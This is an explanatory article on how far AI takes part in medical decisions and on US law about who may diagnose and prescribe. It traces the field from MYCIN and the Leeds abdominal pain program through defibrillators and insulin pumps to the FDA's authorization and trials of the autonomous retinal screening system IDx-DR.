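# Who decides in clinical AI: levels of AI involvement in medical decisions and the law on who may make them

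## What a clinical decision is and whom the law lets make it

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software used in patient care. It may find signs of disease in an image, estimate a risk, recommend a treatment or, in a few uses, make the decision without a clinician. Researchers built well-known advisory programs in the 1970s, and for decades nearly all such software left the decision to a physician or nurse. Since 2018, regulators have allowed a few systems to issue a result that counts as the diagnosis. Most of the law on who may diagnose, treat and prescribe predates all of this software and was written on the assumption that a licensed person makes the decision.

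### The parts of one decision

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has taken lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, for six years, and her prescription has run out. The seemingly small decision of whether to renew it has five parts.

Someone has to gather the facts: what she takes, how she feels, what her blood pressure is, and whether recent blood tests show healthy kidneys and a normal potassium level, since lisinopril can disturb both. Someone has to interpret those facts to judge whether the drug still works and is still safe for her. Someone then has to choose whether to renew the prescription, change the dose, switch drugs or stop. Authorizing gives the choice legal force, so that a pharmacist may dispense the tablets. Acting means that the pharmacist dispenses them and she takes them.

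In an ordinary clinic, a medical assistant takes the patient's blood pressure, a laboratory measures the potassium, a physician interprets the results and recommends renewing a prescription, the patient agrees, the physician signs, and a pharmacist dispenses the drug. The law sometimes specifies who may perform a step. For controlled drugs such as opioids, *Persons entitled to issue prescriptions*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets only an authorized practitioner issue the prescription, though the practitioner's employee or agent may pass it on to the pharmacist.

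Physicians and regulators disagree about how much interpretation a prescription renewal needs. The American College of Physicians, a professional society, wrote to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board that a renewal may require reviewing new symptoms, laboratory results, other illnesses, drug interactions and whether the patient takes the tablets as directed. It added that a refill request sometimes reveals a worsening condition. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), however, primary care clinics frequently send renewals to a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with limited review of recent tests or changes in the patient's health. The office was defending its own AI pilot, and it conceded that national data on the depth of these reviews are scarce. Where its description holds, the clinician fully authorizes the renewal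 but does very little interpretation.

The authorization does not always come from a physician either. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that "there is a reason prescription refills require physician authorization," but Utah already makes an exception. As the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out, a pharmacist there may give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug that the patient is currently using and that the pharmacy has on file. The pharmacist does not need the prescriber's authorization and may supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. The pharmacist can base the decision on a dispensing record, which shows what the patient collected and when, but not how well her kidneys work. However, the patient may be there in person, and a commentator in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy trade magazine, observed that a pharmacist can measure the blood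 pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, which an online AI system cannot do.

### Five degrees of AI involvement

AI can take over any of the five parts, alone or together. The table runs the same renewal through the whole range.

| Degree of AI involvement | What happens to the lisinopril renewal | When a clinician looks at the case |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only decision | A physician reads the chart, asks about symptoms and renews. No AI produces any output about the patient. | Before the renewal |
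| AI-informed decision | Software warns that the last potassium result was high. The physician weighs the warning and decides what to do. | Before the renewal |
| Human-approved AI decision | AI questions the patient, checks the records and proposes a 90-day renewal at the same dose. Nothing reaches the pharmacy until a physician approves it. | Before the renewal, with the AI's answer already on the screen |
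| AI decision checked afterwards | AI sends the renewal to the pharmacy at once. Physicians later review every renewal, or a sample. | After the renewal, and perhaps never if reviewers only sample |
| AI decision without case review | AI sends the renewal. The company may track totals, such as complaints, but nobody reviews individual cases as a matter of course. | Only if someone reports a problem |

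Software that informs a clinician who still makes the decision is usually called "clinical decision support". "Autonomous AI" means AI whose output counts as the decision without a clinician interpreting the case first, whether the decision is checked afterwards or the case is never reviewed. Published autonomy scales, most of them from 2020 or later, divide the range of AI involvement at other points.

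The distinction between AI-informed and human-approved decisions is less sharp than it looks in the table, because a clinician makes the final decision in both. But a physician who gets a warning about potassium still has to work out what to do, whereas one who gets a finished renewal only has to click. People also tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. If the physician clicks through a hundred renewals an hour, the process is close to autonomous in practice, even though the decisions are legally human-approved.

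Checking afterwards has a different weakness, which is that a patient may be harmed before the mistake is found, especially if the harm comes quickly. A reviewer who spots a mistaken 90-day renewal the next morning can call the patient and prevent most of the harm. If the mistake only turns up in a monthly sample, it is probably too late to do that, though finding it may still protect later patients.

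One product can also work at several degrees of AI involvement. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in a Utah pilot that began in January 2026, physicians were still reviewing every AI prescription renewal in July. The company expected to move to automated refills, with its chatbot passing harder cases to a physician.

American prescribers mostly oppose letting AI prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 of them and found that 23.5% supported it for renewals of low-risk drugs in patients without complex illness, the category closest to the lisinopril case. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for renewals of high-risk drugs. Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, so these figures are at best a rough guide to the whole profession.

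### Licences and the ban on unlicensed practice

A licence is a government's permission to practise a health profession. In the United States, each state grants its own licences and punishes people who practise without one. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this power as constitutional in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889).

An 1882 West Virginia law gave physicians three ways to qualify: a diploma from a reputable medical college, ten years of continuous practice in the state before March 1881, or an examination. Frank Dent had practised in Newburg only since 1876. He held a diploma from an "eclectic" college in Cincinnati (eclectic physicians relied heavily on plant remedies), but members of the State Board of Health refused to accept the college as reputable. A jury found Dent guilty of practising without a certificate, and the court fined him $50, the lowest amount the statute allowed.

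Dent argued that the state had taken away his established livelihood without due process of law. Justice Stephen Field, writing for the Court, rejected the argument. Anyone may need a physician, Field reasoned, but few people can judge whether a particular physician has the necessary learning and skill, so patients have to rely on a licence from a body that can. A state may therefore bar unlicensed people from practising, provided that its requirements suit the profession and that a candidate can meet them through reasonable study. It may also add conditions as medical knowledge advances. In 1903 Justice Brewer wrote for the same court that a state's power to set qualifications and punish violators was "not open to question".

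Field's reasoning applies readily to software, since a patient is no better at judging a prescribing program than at judging a stranger who prescribes. The tests in the West Virginia statute fit software poorly, because a program can take an examination but has no diploma or years in practice.

Modern statutes define the practice of medicine very broadly. Under the Utah Code, it includes diagnosing, treating or prescribing for any human disease or condition "by any means or instrumentality". A diagnosis counts even if the person making it never meets the patient and works from information that someone else supplied. So a person without a licence cannot avoid the rule by using a computer. It is less clear whether the definition covers a computer that makes individual decisions without a person involved, because it refers to acts "by an individual". The matching prohibition, in the Utah Code's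 *Unlawful and Unprofessional Conduct*, covers conduct "by any person" who lacks the required licence. A lawyer could argue from these words that AI falls outside the ban, or that the company running it is the person in breach.

Federal drug law relies on the same licences. Under one test in the U.S. Code, a drug is prescription-only if it is unsafe to use except under the supervision of "a practitioner licensed by law". Congress thus requires a prescription for such drugs but lets the states decide who may write one.

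### Scope of practice, delegation and standing orders

Physicians have never held this authority alone. Scope of practice is the set of acts that a licence allows its holder to perform. A registered nurse may give lisinopril that someone else has prescribed but ordinarily may not prescribe it. Nurse practitioners, who have graduate training, may diagnose and prescribe, independently in many states and under an agreement with a physician in others. Physician assistants also diagnose and prescribe, usually under a physician's supervision or in formal collaboration with one. The Utah Code allows for these professions by excluding from the practice of medicine most acts that a person performs under another health licence. A nurse practitioner can therefore lawfully renew the same prescription that it could be an offence for the clinic's receptionist to renew.

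Delegation means that a licensed clinician assigns a task to someone else, who may be unlicensed, and stays responsible for it. A 2006 version of the Utah Code described a medical assistant as an unlicensed individual who carries out specific tasks for a physician under "direct and immediate supervision". Under looser forms of supervision, the supervisor may be elsewhere in the building, be reachable by telephone, or read the charts later. Some states have required physicians to review a share of their physician assistants' charts after the fact. Checking a sample of decisions that have already taken effect is thus an old practice in medicine, but a physician assistant, unlike an AI system, has passed an examination and can lose a licence.

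Standing orders come closest to what software does. A standing order is a written instruction, signed in advance by a physician or another authorized prescriber, that lets nurses or pharmacists perform a named act for any patient who meets its criteria. Clinics commonly use them for vaccinations. One for blood pressure drugs might allow a nurse to renew lisinopril for 90 days if the patient's last reading was below 140/90 and kidney and potassium tests from the past year were normal. The physician authorizes the renewal before anyone checks the patient's results, and may never think about that patient individually. A simple computer program could apply those criteria as well as the nurse does, but the nurse might also notice something the order left out, such as a swollen lip, which can be a sign of a dangerous reaction to lisinopril. AI that has learned its criteria from data poses a further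 problem, because the physician who signs for it usually cannot read them in advance.

Many states also limit what companies may do, under the corporate practice of medicine doctrine. Usually, a business owned by non-physicians may neither employ physicians to treat patients nor control their clinical judgement. Exceptions are common, especially for hospitals, and the details differ between states. According to USLegal, a legal reference site, Utah prohibits a person or entity with a financial interest in a physician's practice from substantially interfering with the physician's lawful and competent work. Under the Utah Code, a non-physician who directs a physician to withhold or change care that the physician has ordered is also practising medicine.

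An owner who told clinic physicians to renew every blood pressure prescription without looking at test results would come into conflict with rules like these. The doctrine developed long before an owner could get the same result by changing a threshold in a program.

### States regulate practice, the FDA regulates products

In the conventional account of American health law, the states regulate the practice of medicine and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products. The FDA's power over products rests on Congress's authority over interstate commerce, according to Health Law Advisor. The FDA states that it has no authority to regulate a physician's or nurse's practice. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), federal device law does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship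 with the patient. In the lisinopril case, the FDA decides whether a company may sell the drug and the blood pressure monitor, and for what uses, while Utah decides who may read the monitor and renew the prescription.

The division between federal regulation of medical products and state regulation of medical practice has never been strict. Federal law also controls who may prescribe opioids. States were long the main regulators of drug compounding, in which pharmacists mix medicines to order, until contaminated injections from one compounding pharmacy caused a deadly outbreak of fungal meningitis in 2012. Autonomous AI is also hard to classify, because it is a product that a company sells but it does what a practitioner does. ABC News reported that the company behind the Utah pilot regards its AI as part of state-regulated practice, while some experts think it falls under the FDA's authority.

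European Union rules govern the safety and marketing of medical devices, while each member state organizes its own health care and decides who may practise. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees drugs and devices, and professional bodies such as the General Medical Council register the professionals who use them.

### The patient's part, and the measures of good care

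The patient makes much of the decision, so none of these rules gives the clinician all of it. Informed consent is a patient's agreement to care after the clinician has explained what matters to the choice. For example, a physician tells the woman that lisinopril can cause a dry cough and, rarely, dangerous swelling, and describes the alternatives. She then agrees to take it. The right to refuse lets an adult who is capable of deciding turn down care, even when refusing is medically unwise. The woman may decline the renewal even if her physician warns her about strokes.

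The standard of care is the level of skill and caution the law expects from a reasonably careful clinician of the same kind in the same situation. A physician who renewed lisinopril for years without checking the patient's kidney function would probably fall below it. Courts use this standard in malpractice cases to judge what a clinician did for one patient.

Engineers and regulators judge a test or an AI system by its results over many patients, most often using sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test flags. If 100 people have high blood pressure and a screening device flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test clears. If 100 people have normal blood pressure and the device clears 80 of them, its specificity is 80%. If a test produces a score, lowering the cut-off for a flag generally raises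 sensitivity and reduces specificity, so whoever sets the cut-off decides how many missed cases to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

The chance that a flagged person is ill depends on how common the illness is, as well as on these two numbers. If the same device screens 1,000 people of whom 100 have high blood pressure, it flags 90 of them and also 180 of the 900 healthy people, so two-thirds of the people it flags are healthy. If a clinician checks each result, those 180 errors mostly waste time and cause worry, but if the flag itself triggers a prescription, 180 healthy people get a drug they do not need.

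## 1970 to 2015: programs that advised and devices that acted

From the 1970s onward, researchers wrote programs that matched specialists on some diagnoses and prescriptions, but clinicians still made the decisions. Over the same decades, implanted devices began to shock patients' hearts without a clinician's approval, and by 2013 Americans could wear an insulin pump that shut itself off. The devices took over decisions first, though most handled far simpler medical questions than the programs did.

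### MYCIN

MYCIN was a Stanford University program that recommended antibiotics, at first for bacteria in the blood and later also for infectious meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Physicians must often treat these infections before a laboratory identifies the organism, so the program had to work from incomplete evidence.

Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules drawn from specialists, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives an example of a rule for identifying an organism. If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The .8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true), where 0 means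 that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances out.

The facts in a rule had certainty factors too. In Shortliffe's example, the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape is likely (.8) and the aerobic growth is less likely (.6). MYCIN took the lowest figure, .6, as its confidence in the three conditions together, and multiplied it by the rule's own .8 to get .48 for the conclusion. If another rule supported the same conclusion at .5, MYCIN added half the difference between .48 and 1, which gave .74 (.48 + .5 × (1 − .48)). It skipped any rule with a condition at .2 or below.

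The program worked backwards from the choice of drug. That choice depended on the organism's identity, so the program searched for rules that could establish the identity, then for the facts those rules required. It prompted the physician for facts that only the user could supply. The physician could type commands such as WHY and HOW to see its reasoning. Certainty factors were a practical substitute for probabilities. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* later described the theoretical and practical limits of these factors and recommended a method grounded in probability theory.

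*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports MYCIN's best-known test, which was blinded. A physician who did not know the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease faculty, a fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

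The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. Only three of the faculty members matched MYCIN in covering every treatable organism.

MYCIN led the best faculty member by just two ratings out of 80, so the result shows only that it was about as good as the specialists. The sample was small, at ten cases, and nobody treated a patient on the program's advice. The low scores all round also show how much the judges disagreed. In one case MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone, but the other four judges wanted a second drug and marked the answer unacceptable.

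### The Leeds abdominal pain program

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, applied statistics to diagnosing sudden abdominal pain, which can have a minor cause or a serious one such as appendicitis. His group's program compared a new patient's symptoms with records of earlier patients and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses.

The calculation starts with how common each diagnosis is. In the group's 1971 series, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain, meaning that nobody found a cause needing surgery. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pain has moved to the lower right in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of those with non-specific pain. For a patient with this symptom, the program multiplies .28 by .60 and .49 by .15, which makes appendicitis a little over twice as likely as non-specific pain. A second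 sign, present in 70% of the appendicitis patients and 20% of the others, raises the odds to eight to one. This method assumes that, among patients with the same disease, one finding does not make another more likely, which is rarely quite true.

For most of 1971, the group ran the program on 304 patients arriving at the General Infirmary in Leeds. It used the findings that a registrar, a surgeon in training, had recorded on first seeing each patient, and the clinical team did not see its diagnosis. The program's top diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient, even though that clinician often did the examination hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The group calculated that following the program would have led to six needless operations for suspected appendicitis, whereas the surgeons had performed more than twenty.

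The program did less well elsewhere. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied 16,737 patients at eight British centres before and after the centres began using the program. The program was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors entered, though they tended to leave out the obvious ones. The diagnostic accuracy of the first doctor to see the patient rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the share of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

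The computer accounted for only part of the improvement. At four of the centres, the researchers measured the effects of the form and the computer separately. A structured paper form for recording symptoms by itself raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and adding the computer raised it to 64.8%. More than half of the gain therefore came from getting doctors to ask the right questions and write down the answers.

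### Why the programs stayed advisers

MYCIN never entered routine use, and its makers mostly blamed practical obstacles. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take 30 minutes, or an hour when the machine was busy. Most physicians were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. Work on the program stopped in late 1978, and new antibiotics soon made its knowledge out of date.

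The Leeds program was quicker, but Hasman pointed out in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that, at about five minutes per case, it was still too slow for a clinician seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. It was also hard to transfer between hospitals because their clinicians understood the same terms differently, which could make the program's probabilities wrong and even dangerous. Attempts to extend it to related conditions, such as gynaecological disorders, failed.

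Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians, 85 of whom had signed up for a course on medical computing and so were probably more sympathetic than most. On average, the physicians thought advisory programs were slightly unlikely to cause serious legal and ethical problems such as malpractice suits. They most wanted a program to explain its advice, an idea that Congress later built into its legal test for decision support software, and they did not demand perfect diagnoses. Of fifteen possible requirements, they rated lowest the proposal that such a program should become the standard for acceptable medical practice. *Why doctors don't use computers* found that practising physicians worried more than students and residents about what computers might do to their professional role, and that such attitudes affected how much physicians used a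 hospital's information system.

Fear of lawsuits therefore does not seem to have kept MYCIN off the wards. Slow terminals and retyping are enough to explain its absence. But a better workflow would not have let MYCIN make the decisions, as its successor, ONCOCIN, illustrates. Stanford's cancer clinic began using ONCOCIN in 1981 to propose chemotherapy for patients in treatment studies. It took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that physicians had to fill in anyway. The physician could still accept or change each proposal, which makes this an early human-approved decision. De Dombal, whom Hasman quotes as saying that "support systems are to support", wanted no more than that for the Leeds program.

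### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Mammography software overcame the workflow problem because nobody had to type in symptoms. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. The radiologist read the images first, then looked at the spots the software had marked as suspicious, and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for the software in the early 2000s, and by the end of that decade American radiologists were using it on most screening mammograms.

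The large studies came after the payments. Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that after American centres installed the software, their radiologists recalled more healthy women and ordered more biopsies without clearly finding more cancers. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of mammograms read with and without the software and found no improvement on any measure. Among radiologists who read mammograms both ways, sensitivity was lower with the software. Neither study assigned women at random, but both were very large and reached similar conclusions.

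The low rate of breast cancer among screened women, about five in every 1,000, explains much of this. If software puts two marks on each woman's images, more than 99% of the 2,000 marks are false alarms, and a radiologist who dismisses marks all day may well dismiss one that shows a cancer. Some radiologists may also have looked less carefully when the software marked nothing. Keeping a clinician in charge did not make the software useful. The AI that screening services began testing in the 2020s learns from far more images and works differently.

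### Defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping. The person collapses within seconds, and the chance of survival falls with every minute before an electric shock restores a normal rhythm.

An automated external defibrillator (AED), often kept on the wall of an airport or gym, reads the heart's electrical signal through two pads on the chest. Its software examines a few seconds of signal at a time and measures features such as the rate, height and regularity of the waves. If enough of these segments fit ventricular fibrillation or a dangerously fast rhythm from the ventricles, the AED charges and advises a shock. Fully automatic models then deliver the shock after a warning, while the more common semi-automatic models deliver it only when the rescuer presses a button. If too few segments fit, neither type will deliver a shock.

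Rescuers who press that button are confirming that nobody is touching the patient. Most of them cannot read a heart tracing, so they cannot check the diagnosis the software has already made. They do make one important medical judgement beforehand, because the AED should be used only on someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally. Fibrillation is common in such people, so a shock recommendation is usually right.

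In the United States, a physician usually has to prescribe an AED before an organization can buy one, without knowing who will be treated with it. The FDA cleared a home model for sale without a prescription in 2004. States began passing laws to protect lay rescuers from negligence suits in the 1990s, and the federal Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000 covers those whom state law does not protect. The federal protection excludes gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also excludes licensed health professionals who use an AED as part of their job, and they are still held to the ordinary standard of care.

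Implantable defibrillators can act without anyone else present. Surgeons in Baltimore implanted the first in a patient in 1980, and the FDA approved the device in 1985. A wire in the heart measures the time between beats. If the rate stays above a set threshold for long enough, a modern device checks whether the rhythm looks dangerous, for example by comparing the shape of each beat with the patient's normal one. It may first try a painless burst of rapid pacing, and it delivers a shock if that fails.

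The patient consents to the implant, and a physician sets the threshold and the waiting time. In 2012 Arthur Moss and colleagues published a randomized trial of 1,500 patients with the device. Some had it set to treat rhythms of 170 beats a minute or faster, and others only rhythms of 200 or faster. The patients with the higher threshold received far fewer needless treatments, and fewer of them died. The physician who picks the threshold in effect decides about every later shock, and for years many physicians chose one that was too low.

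### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive, but too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, sometimes during sleep. In 2013 the FDA approved a pump linked to a glucose sensor under the skin. When the reading falls to a preset limit, the pump sounds an alarm and stops delivering insulin for up to two hours. The wearer can restart delivery sooner.

A pump that can also increase the dose carries more risk, and the FDA approved the first of these in 2016. Every five minutes, its software compares the glucose reading with a target. It then adjusts the background insulin according to how far the reading is from the target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing, allowing for insulin still active in the body. It can make up to 288 adjustments a day. Engineers call the system a "hybrid" closed loop because the wearer must still enter the carbohydrates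 in each meal. A clinician prescribes the pump and helps choose its settings, and the wearer can switch the automatic mode off.

### What made automatic action acceptable

These devices and the Leeds program, with its seven diagnoses, all had narrow tasks. They differed more in their input, because a defibrillator measures voltage and a pump's sensor measures glucose, whereas the Leeds program depended on what a doctor meant by a word like "tenderness". Leeds also had a surgeon on hand who usually had an hour to think, and nobody has that much time during fibrillation.

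Time pressure is a weaker explanation for why the insulin pump acts on its own. A person could make any one of its adjustments, but nobody could make all 288 each day, especially while asleep.

Each device also had some form of permission in advance. For implants and pumps, a physician's prescription and settings work much like a standing order, and the patient has agreed to them. With a public AED, the patient cannot agree, so the law presumes that someone unconscious and dying would want the shock.

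The devices also took over few decisions that clinicians would otherwise have made. Without an AED, a collapsed traveller would usually have had no one nearby who could diagnose fibrillation. Before automatic pumps, people with diabetes or their parents already adjusted the insulin themselves between appointments. A program that renews lisinopril prescriptions has a narrow task and some measurable signals, but it takes over a decision that a physician would otherwise have signed off on, and there is normally time for the physician to review it.

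## 2016 to 2020: the first diagnosis issued without a physician

In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Sixteen months later, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and returns a result that no clinician has to interpret. The exemption applies only if a clinician can check the software's reasoning. The makers of IDx-DR designed it for clinics where often nobody could check its reasoning, and they had to show in a trial that its results were accurate enough to use unchecked.

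### The Cures Act test

A company may need the FDA's permission before it sells a medical device, and getting that permission can take a clinical trial. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the Act's four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It is not intended to analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of readings such as a heart tracing.
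- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

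The exemption strictly limits the data that software may use. A potassium result in a patient's chart counts as medical information, so exempt software may use it. Software that turns the chemical signal into that result is a device, and so is software that reads a continuous glucose sensor. The FDA therefore continued to regulate insulin pumps, defibrillators and mammography software. The exemption also excludes software that advises patients instead of professionals.

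Independent review matters most to the question of who decides, because it relies on the clinician to catch errors that the FDA would otherwise look for before sale. The FDA recommends telling the clinician, in plain language, what data the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, and what patient information is missing. One of the agency's examples is software trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. It remains a device, partly because the clinician cannot find out which variables led to a recommendation.

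MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands gave explanations of roughly this kind. It would probably still count as a medical device today because it advised on meningitis, which requires urgent decisions, and the FDA holds that clinicians making such decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

The test concerns what the developer intends and what the clinician could review. A weakness is that the software keeps its exemption even if a clinician approves every suggestion without reading the explanation.

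### Software that gives one answer

In its September 2022 guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA interpreted the condition about recommendations narrowly. Software could offer a clinician a list of options, even a ranked one, but it was a device if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, or a risk score for a particular disease. The agency's reason was that it thought automation bias was more likely when a clinician sees a single answer.

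In its 2019 draft, the FDA had proposed to ask whether software "informs" or "drives" a clinician's management of a patient, but it abandoned that approach in 2022, as the law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the new guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that some of the FDA's requirements had no basis in the statute. They had a point, since the statute does not mention how many options software must offer. The FDA's worry about automation bias was also reasonable, though a ranked list may not help much if clinicians simply pick the first item.

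The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. Under the revision, a specific output or directive still fails the test. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy known as enforcement discretion. For example, software may now recommend one particular antibiotic after considering a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The same policy covers software that estimates the risk of future heart trouble, unless it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

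FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) called this change "perhaps the most substantive and significant, but also a bit confusing". The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcement without a new law. The guidance gives seven examples but no general test for when only one option is appropriate. Specialists can disagree about that, as they did when judging MYCIN's prescriptions.

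Under the new policy, software that reads a chart and proposes a lisinopril renewal to a physician could probably avoid FDA review. Software that sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy would not support a professional's decision, so neither the exemption nor the new policy would cover it.

### How IDx-DR reads an eye

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but the condition often causes no symptoms until late. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, reported that more than 24,000 Americans lose vision to it each year. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes had eye examinations as often as recommended. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, founded IDx to bring the examination into primary care. The company,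 now called Digital Diagnostics, sells its IDx-DR system as LumineticsCore.

A clinic employee takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and one on the fovea (the centre of sharp vision). In the trial, the employees had never photographed eyes and had four hours of training. Within seconds, a first algorithm checks whether the pictures show the right area and whether the focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If not, the employee tries again. After three failed attempts, the employee widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times.

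A second algorithm then checks for the lesions that eye doctors look for, using separate detectors for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn visual patterns from examples, and their developers trained them on more than a million small patches of retinal images. The microaneurysm detector uses a bank of image filters instead. Another program, trained separately, combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient.

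The developers chose this design over a single network trained directly on whole images and their diagnoses. They argued that the lesions look alike in people of every race, so the system should be less prone to racial bias. The trial found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but only 12 people in the main analysis were Asian.

According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the system returns one of two results if the images are good enough. Either it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye care professional, or the result is negative and the patient should be retested in 12 months. It does not report a probability or list the lesions for a clinician to weigh. If the images are too poor for a result, then under the label, the clinic should retest the patient immediately or refer them. This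 matters because 10 of the 33 people in the trial whose images were too poor had the disease.

### The trial of 900 people

IDx funded the trial, and its founder was the lead author. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and barred the company from accessing the software or the results until the data were final.

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. After the clinic's employee used IDx-DR, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the AI's result. A person counted as having the disease if either eye had more than mild retinopathy or diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina.

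IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After planned statistical adjustments, Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, against preset goals of 85% and 82.5%. The system gave a result for 96.1% of the people the readers could grade, although almost a quarter of participants needed eye drops first.

The sensitivity result is a little weaker than it sounds. Its confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% goal. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. The main analysis also left out 40 people whose reference images the readers could not fully grade. If the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

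Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were milder. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy, but it missed 3 of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. Of the 238 people it flagged, 65 (about 27%) did not have the disease by the main standard.

Abràmoff and colleagues noted that in earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining patients had found only 33% to 73% of the cases identified by the same grading standard. This trial did not compare IDx-DR with ophthalmologists examining the same patients, so it does not show that the AI was better. An ophthalmologist can also notice other diseases. IDx-DR gave a negative result to six of the eleven participants who had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma.

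### Why the FDA accepted it

On 11 April 2018, three months after IDx applied, the FDA authorized the system through its De Novo route for new kinds of device that pose low or moderate risk. The agency's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, limits the system to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. It also requires a training programme for operators and a plan for deciding when a change to the software needs a new FDA review.

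The FDA relied heavily on what would happen after a mistake. Retinopathy usually worsens slowly, so later screenings can catch a case that the AI misses. A false positive leads to an eye examination, which is already recommended once a year as standard care. The FDA could therefore accept an unchecked result from IDx-DR because there would normally be plenty of time to correct it, whereas the case for defibrillators was based on the lack of time.

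That argument assumes that patients return for screening, but the system exists because so many do not. A woman who gets a false negative and then skips the next three years of screening may lose vision that an earlier referral could have saved. But if she would not otherwise have been examined, the AI has probably not made her worse off, unless the negative result reassured her enough to skip later screening.

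### Two trials of what happens in practice

The 2018 trial measured accuracy, while two later randomized trials measured whether the system changed the care people received. Abràmoff was an author of both later trials.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 at an American diabetes centre. One group had the AI examination during their visit, and the other got a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

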